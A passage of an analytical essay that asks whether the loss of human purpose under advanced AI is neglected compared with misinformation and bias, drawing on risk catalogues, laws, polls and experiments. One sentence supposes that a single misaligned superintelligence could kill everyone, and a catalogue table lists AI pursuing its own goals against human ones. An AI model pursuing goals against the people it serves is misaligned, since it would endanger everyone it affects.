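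Cowen also expects the change to be slow. The United States took about 40 years to make the best use of electricity. He thinks AI will take less time than that, but much longer than the year or two that some people he knows at Anthropic expect. In the meantime, he predicts a lot of work gathering data for AI systems, running experiments, and helping other countries adopt the technology in ways they can accept. He also expects people to argue about how much authority governments and AI systems should have. He thinks AI systems will be better at this argument than people, but he doesn't think people will leave it to them.

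In his view, the danger is exhaustion. He says AI has made him busier, and that if he were eighteen he would feel he had to work very hard not to fall behind. He thinks leisure will come eventually, but at 64 he doesn't expect to see it unless AI extends his life a lot. Like Keynes's three-hour shifts, this work would postpone the problem of purpose rather than solve it.

Cowen rejects the prediction of mass unemployment and assumes throughout that many jobs will still require humans, but the purpose argument is about what happens if they don't. He is also too quick to equate being busy with having meaning. A student who learns every new AI model because she fears competition from other students may have a dramatic life without thinking any of it is worthwhile.

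Mathematicians' experience since then fits Cowen's forecast only in part. Duminil-Copin lost the problems he had hoped to work on, and he lost them overnight rather than over decades. But he and his colleagues now have to decide what mathematical research is for and how universities should support it, which is the kind of rebuilding Cowen described.

If Cowen is right about the timing, most people alive now have longer to wait before machines make them unnecessary. But people will make many of the choices that could last during the years of rebuilding. Those who design the new institutions will settle how much their grandchildren get to decide and do for themselves, and they may be too exhausted to give it much thought.

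### Which problem is more difficult

The two questions might also be equally difficult to answer. A catastrophe such as human extinction would at least be easy to recognize as a failure.

Purpose has no such test, and a whole society could lose it without noticing. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. It is also harder for people to agree on values than on staying alive. A third reader of *Against Maxipok* observed that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would struggle to agree on which values should last.

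Forethought estimates that work on making the future better is 10 to 100 times less tractable than work on survival. MacAskill considers this the strongest objection to his view. *How to Make the Future Better* says the case "stands or falls" with what people can do, and describes its own suggestions as only potential actions. But Forethought's researchers were once very sceptical about work on AI safety too, and changed their minds after years of research and new organisations had made it practicable. Researchers made progress partly by working on small versions of the problem in existing AI systems. Small versions of the problem of purpose also exist, among retired people, Go players and mathematicians.

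The lack of a test matters less if purpose doesn't need one answer for everybody. A single misaligned superintelligence might be enough to kill everyone, so alignment may have to work the first time and every time after that. But the teacher can try gardening, hate it, and join a choir without harming the doctor, who may be happy with her cello. Purpose is the easier problem in this respect, because people can make billions of separate attempts, and most failures will leave them free to try again.

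But they couldn't handle every part of it individually. The teacher can choose his hobbies, but he can't decide alone whether parents may design their children's desires or whether machines may govern. Those decisions would affect everyone, including people not yet born, and a society that got them wrong might not get another chance.

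## Which AI questions get attention

People will probably make better decisions about their children's desires, or about government by machines, if someone has thought about these questions beforehand. According to the neglect claim, too few people are doing so, and far more are working on misinformation and bias.

### The people who make the claim

A question about AI can get less attention even from people who think it is the most important one, because it falls outside their field. An essay in The Strategist called the ability to live meaningful lives "the deeper issue" behind the familiar worries about AI. The essay opened a series on AI, but it announced that the series would focus on security and international affairs because The Strategist's publisher studies national security.

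Brady (2026), a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar complaint in January. He fears that society will let technology companies define AI by the profit it can make. The issue, he wrote, "goes far beyond regulating, for example, 'deepfakes' or 'disinformation'", and includes lost jobs and perhaps a loss of meaning. He doubts that Congress or the courts can deal with it, and worries that universities, though better equipped, will move too slowly.

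M. Anthony Mills of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, proposed in *A President's Council On Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2023) that the White House form a body like President George W. Bush's council on bioethics. It would consider the best means to given ends, but also "the ends we ought to be pursuing in the first place". The White House never formed one, so in February 2026 the institute announced its own, with nineteen members. Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, says that other ethics councils take positions on job loss, bias and the trade-off between speed and safety, but don't address the deepest questions about meaning and purpose.

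These writers address more than one question. The Strategist's essay is about a superintelligence that does what people want. Boyd starts with today's chatbots and asks whether it would matter to a grateful student that ChatGPT had written his teacher's lecture. The teacher in that example still has a job and a class that needs him. Journalists and teachers argue constantly about chatbots in schools, but far fewer people write about a post-instrumental world. How neglected the question of human purpose looks therefore depends a good deal on which of these subjects one counts.

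### What the risk catalogues count

The best numbers come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which catalogues risks listed by other researchers, companies and governments. The March 2026 version includes 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorts most of these risks into 24 categories.

| Category | Share of documents that cover it | Share of all risks |
|---|---|---|
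| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 51% | 6% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 49% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 37% | 3% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 34% | 3% |
| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32% | 2% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |
| Loss of meaning or purpose | no category | no category |

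Two of the categories come close to human purpose. Loss of agency includes people losing the ability to shape a fulfilling life, and devaluation of effort includes people caring less about human skill. About a third of the documents cover each of them, roughly half as many as cover discrimination but nearly as many as cover false information. The gap is smaller than the neglect claim implies. But much of the material on devaluation is about copyright and artists' incomes, and much of that on agency is about people who let AI make their decisions. The share of documents that discuss purpose itself is probably lower, but the catalogue doesn't include a figure.

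An early draft of the agency category did mention the subject. Its label ended with "loss of skills, autonomy, or meaning", but the next version dropped "meaning". Slattery and colleagues explain that they changed several labels to fit more kinds of AI than language models, but give no specific reason for this change. They also recommend that companies use the categories as a checklist when designing a product. A company that does so will consider privacy, toxic content and the environment, but nothing on the list will prompt it to consider whether its customers will still feel needed.

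The method made it hard for human purpose to score well. The researchers left out documents about a single kind of risk, so a book devoted to purpose, such as *Deep Utopia*, could not have counted. They also left out commentaries and book chapters, and they searched for words such as "risk", "harm" and "hazard", which a philosopher writing about a very good future might never use. Even the typical document they included covers only eight of the 24 categories. If a low share proved neglect, the welfare of AI systems would be much more neglected than human purpose.

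Attention may also be shifting. The share of documents covering the broader group of risks that includes loss of agency and overreliance on AI has risen from 41 per cent in the catalogue's first version to 52 per cent now, while the share covering misinformation has risen from 44 to 47 per cent. The earlier figures come from ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. Experts recommended most of the documents added since, so the change may partly reflect what those experts happened to have read.

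In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts how severe the risks in the same 24 categories could become over five years. The five worst were false information, dangerous capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the experts scored harm in ten areas: physical injury, infrastructure, property, money, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, rights, democratic norms and privacy.

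The doctor in the imagined world is healthy, rich and free, and she faces no discrimination, but nobody needs her. She has suffered no harm in any of the ten areas. Even if all the experts had believed that losing one's purpose is terrible, they could not have recorded that in the survey.

### Laws and the international safety report

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose that they are fake. Its preamble says that AI should serve people, "with the ultimate aim of increasing human well-being", but none of the Act's duties concerns human purpose. The rules on human oversight come closest, since they keep a person involved in important decisions, but they exist to protect the people affected by those decisions, not to give the overseer something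 worthwhile to do.

The two best-known American state laws on advanced AI focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks, which it defines by thresholds such as a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Neither is about misinformation, bias or human purpose, so these laws don't show that purpose gets less attention than the other two.

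The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model classify more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents by the same risk categories. Devaluation of human effort was among the five categories that the fewest documents covered. The five that the most documents covered included security, privacy and the reliability of AI systems, but not misinformation or discrimination. The published ranking gives no percentages, so it doesn't show how large the gaps are.

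The ranking is also rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* reports that most of the documents are American, that many are only proposals, and that the model tends to overstate how much the documents cover. CSET's *Mapping the AI governance landscape* says the team chose its method by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The ranking is weak evidence, but it fits what the individual laws contain.

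The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, fits the neglect claim less well. Slattery and colleagues recorded its 2025 edition as covering discrimination, disinformation and devaluation of effort, but not loss of agency. The February 2026 edition no longer has a section on bias, but it has one on human autonomy, which discusses people who rely on AI for thinking or company. It still has a section on influence and manipulation, and none on meaning or purpose. Page counts would be a poor measure of the attention each risk gets, since the report selects risks that arise from the newest systems, and bias is an old one.

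### What pollsters ask

Polls measure public worry better than catalogues do, but only about the subjects that pollsters choose. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 66 per cent of American adults said they were very or extremely concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. 55 per cent said the same about biased decisions, and 57 per cent about less connection between people. On this evidence, the public worries about losing human connection at least as much as about bias.

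A second Pew report, published in September 2025, covered human abilities. Half of Americans expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 5 per cent expected it to make them better. For creative thinking, 53 per cent expected a decline and 16 per cent an improvement. None of these questions is about being needed, but fears about relationships and creativity are at least close to that subject.

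Pollsters sometimes ask about purpose, as in the survey where most Americans agreed that people need jobs for purpose and dignity. In 2025 the centre at Elon University that later published Brady's essay surveyed about 300 experts on how AI would change twelve human traits by 2035. One was the "sense of identity and purpose", which more of the experts expected to get worse than better. There seems to be no poll that lists misinformation, bias and loss of purpose together and asks people how much they worry about each, so there is no measure of how the public ranks them.

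### Whether one worry drives out another

One objection to giving human purpose more attention is that it would draw attention away from harms AI is doing now. Critics have made the same objection to talk about extinction for years, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, to keep the writing quality similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various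 outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, and how much they would matter.

The frightening headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's capability to cause these harms also rose, by 0.18 points. The second experiment found one sign of distraction. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

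In every group, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* uses the result to argue more generally that people who claim one AI worry distracts from another are usually, but not always, wrong.

If reading about existential risk from AI doesn't make people stop worrying about bias, reading about a loss of human purpose probably won't either. But no participant read about purpose, and reading five headlines once is very different from following a public debate for a year. Participants could also rate every risk a ten, while a legislator with limited time or a foundation with limited money has to choose between risks. The experiment is therefore good evidence about what people worry about, but almost no evidence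 about how they divide their time or money.

It also weakens the neglect claim. If worries don't compete for attention, then concern about misinformation and bias doesn't explain why purpose gets so little, and talking about them less would not help. The subject may simply be hard to get people interested in. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. A teacher's fear that his pupils will stop needing him might fit that list quite well, unlike a discussion of solved worlds and plastic utopias.

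### The case for putting present harms first

The difference in attention may also be justified. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors had extinction in mind, but their argument is stronger against discussing the loss of human purpose, because that loss would come only after AI had succeeded and would leave everyone alive to deal with it.

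Bias also has victims whom researchers can identify. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. The program predicted how much patients would cost rather than how ill they were. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so Black patients had to be sicker to qualify. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that removed 84 per cent of the bias. Nobody can yet identify the people who may one day feel useless, or measure and reduce the harm to them.

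The case is weaker for misinformation. People do see false material produced by AI, but its effects on them are much harder to show. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute who followed the 2024 European and British elections found no evidence that AI fakes had changed a result. If measurable harm were the standard, misinformation might deserve less attention than it gets. Giving it less would narrow the gap in attention between misinformation and human purpose, even if purpose were discussed no more than it is now.

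Supporters of the neglect claim can reply that the remedies for bias exist because people looked for them. Nobody could measure the hospital program's bias until somebody obtained the data. Purpose may likewise look vague because people haven't looked hard enough for ways to study it, and psychologists already have questionnaires that measure how much purpose people feel they have. Some people have also already been hurt by losing it. Duminil-Copin and Zaremsky lost their problems in October, and their distress was as real as the harm from a rejected loan application.

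*Big bang, low bar* offers the further reply that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. This is a good defence of work on extinction risk. It supports work on human purpose only if the loss of purpose would be both large and lasting, and Bostrom and Lederman doubt that this loss would outweigh the gains.

The better argument for giving purpose more attention is that so few people study it that one more could make a noticeable difference, whereas one more researcher on bias, which thousands already study, will probably add little. Purpose doesn't need as many people as bias does, because there are no companies to inspect and no law can make people feel needed. But governments will make some decisions that are hard to reverse, and it would be useful if a few dozen people had studied the likely effects by then.

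### Much talk and little research

People are now talking about this question, though the claim that it is neglected was more believable in 2023, when The Strategist published its essay. In January 2026, Brady wondered whether Pope Leo would write a "defining encyclical" about AI, and Leo signed one four months later. By December, mathematicians had publicly mourned the loss of their problems, and the heads of the largest AI companies had argued over handing control to machines.

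Universities have also raised money for related subjects. In late 2025, the University of Notre Dame received about $50 million from the Lilly Endowment, a foundation, for a network on faith and AI whose themes are dignity, embodiment, love, transcendence and agency. That is a large sum for any branch of ethics, but the network mainly helps churches and schools respond to the AI they already have. The American Enterprise Institute's council is much smaller. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* describes its members as mostly socially conservative, while the institute's *AI Ethics Council* page stresses that they include technical experts and legal scholars as well as theologians.

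AI companies employ philosophers too. Amanda Askell at Anthropic works mainly on how the company's models should behave, which is a different question from human purpose. Iason Gabriel at Google DeepMind has come closer to that question. He led a 2024 study of AI assistants that Slattery and colleagues cite among the few documents warning that AI could keep people from a fulfilling life. Google DeepMind was also behind the review of research on people without jobs, and it supported Jacobs's survey. The work is useful, but it means that a company trying to automate most jobs has paid for some of the best evidence on whether people need them. Nothing in the studies suggests that the company influenced the results, but it would be better if somebody else paid for the next ones.

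Most of the existing work is commentary. Boyd sees this as a strength, writing that many of the most important insights about AI and ethics appear in personal reflections, not in white papers or academic journals. His council plans to offer stories and case studies. Lederman's essay shows how much a personal reflection can do, but neither it nor further essays can settle whether his children's generation will feel the loss as he does, because that is partly a question of fact.

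Research on AI bias has had its own annual conference since 2018 and has standard tests, and New York City requires bias audits of hiring software. Research on purpose after AI has nothing so established, and there seems to be no published count of the people working on it. Even studies of people without work mostly measured things other than purpose. The question still seems to be neglected in research, although at the end of 2026 it was no longer neglected in public debate.

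Some of the missing studies would be cheap. The mathematicians who wrote about their grief in October are easy to find, and a psychologist could ask them the same twenty questions about purpose every autumn. She would also need to recruit a comparison group soon, from a field that AI has not yet overtaken.
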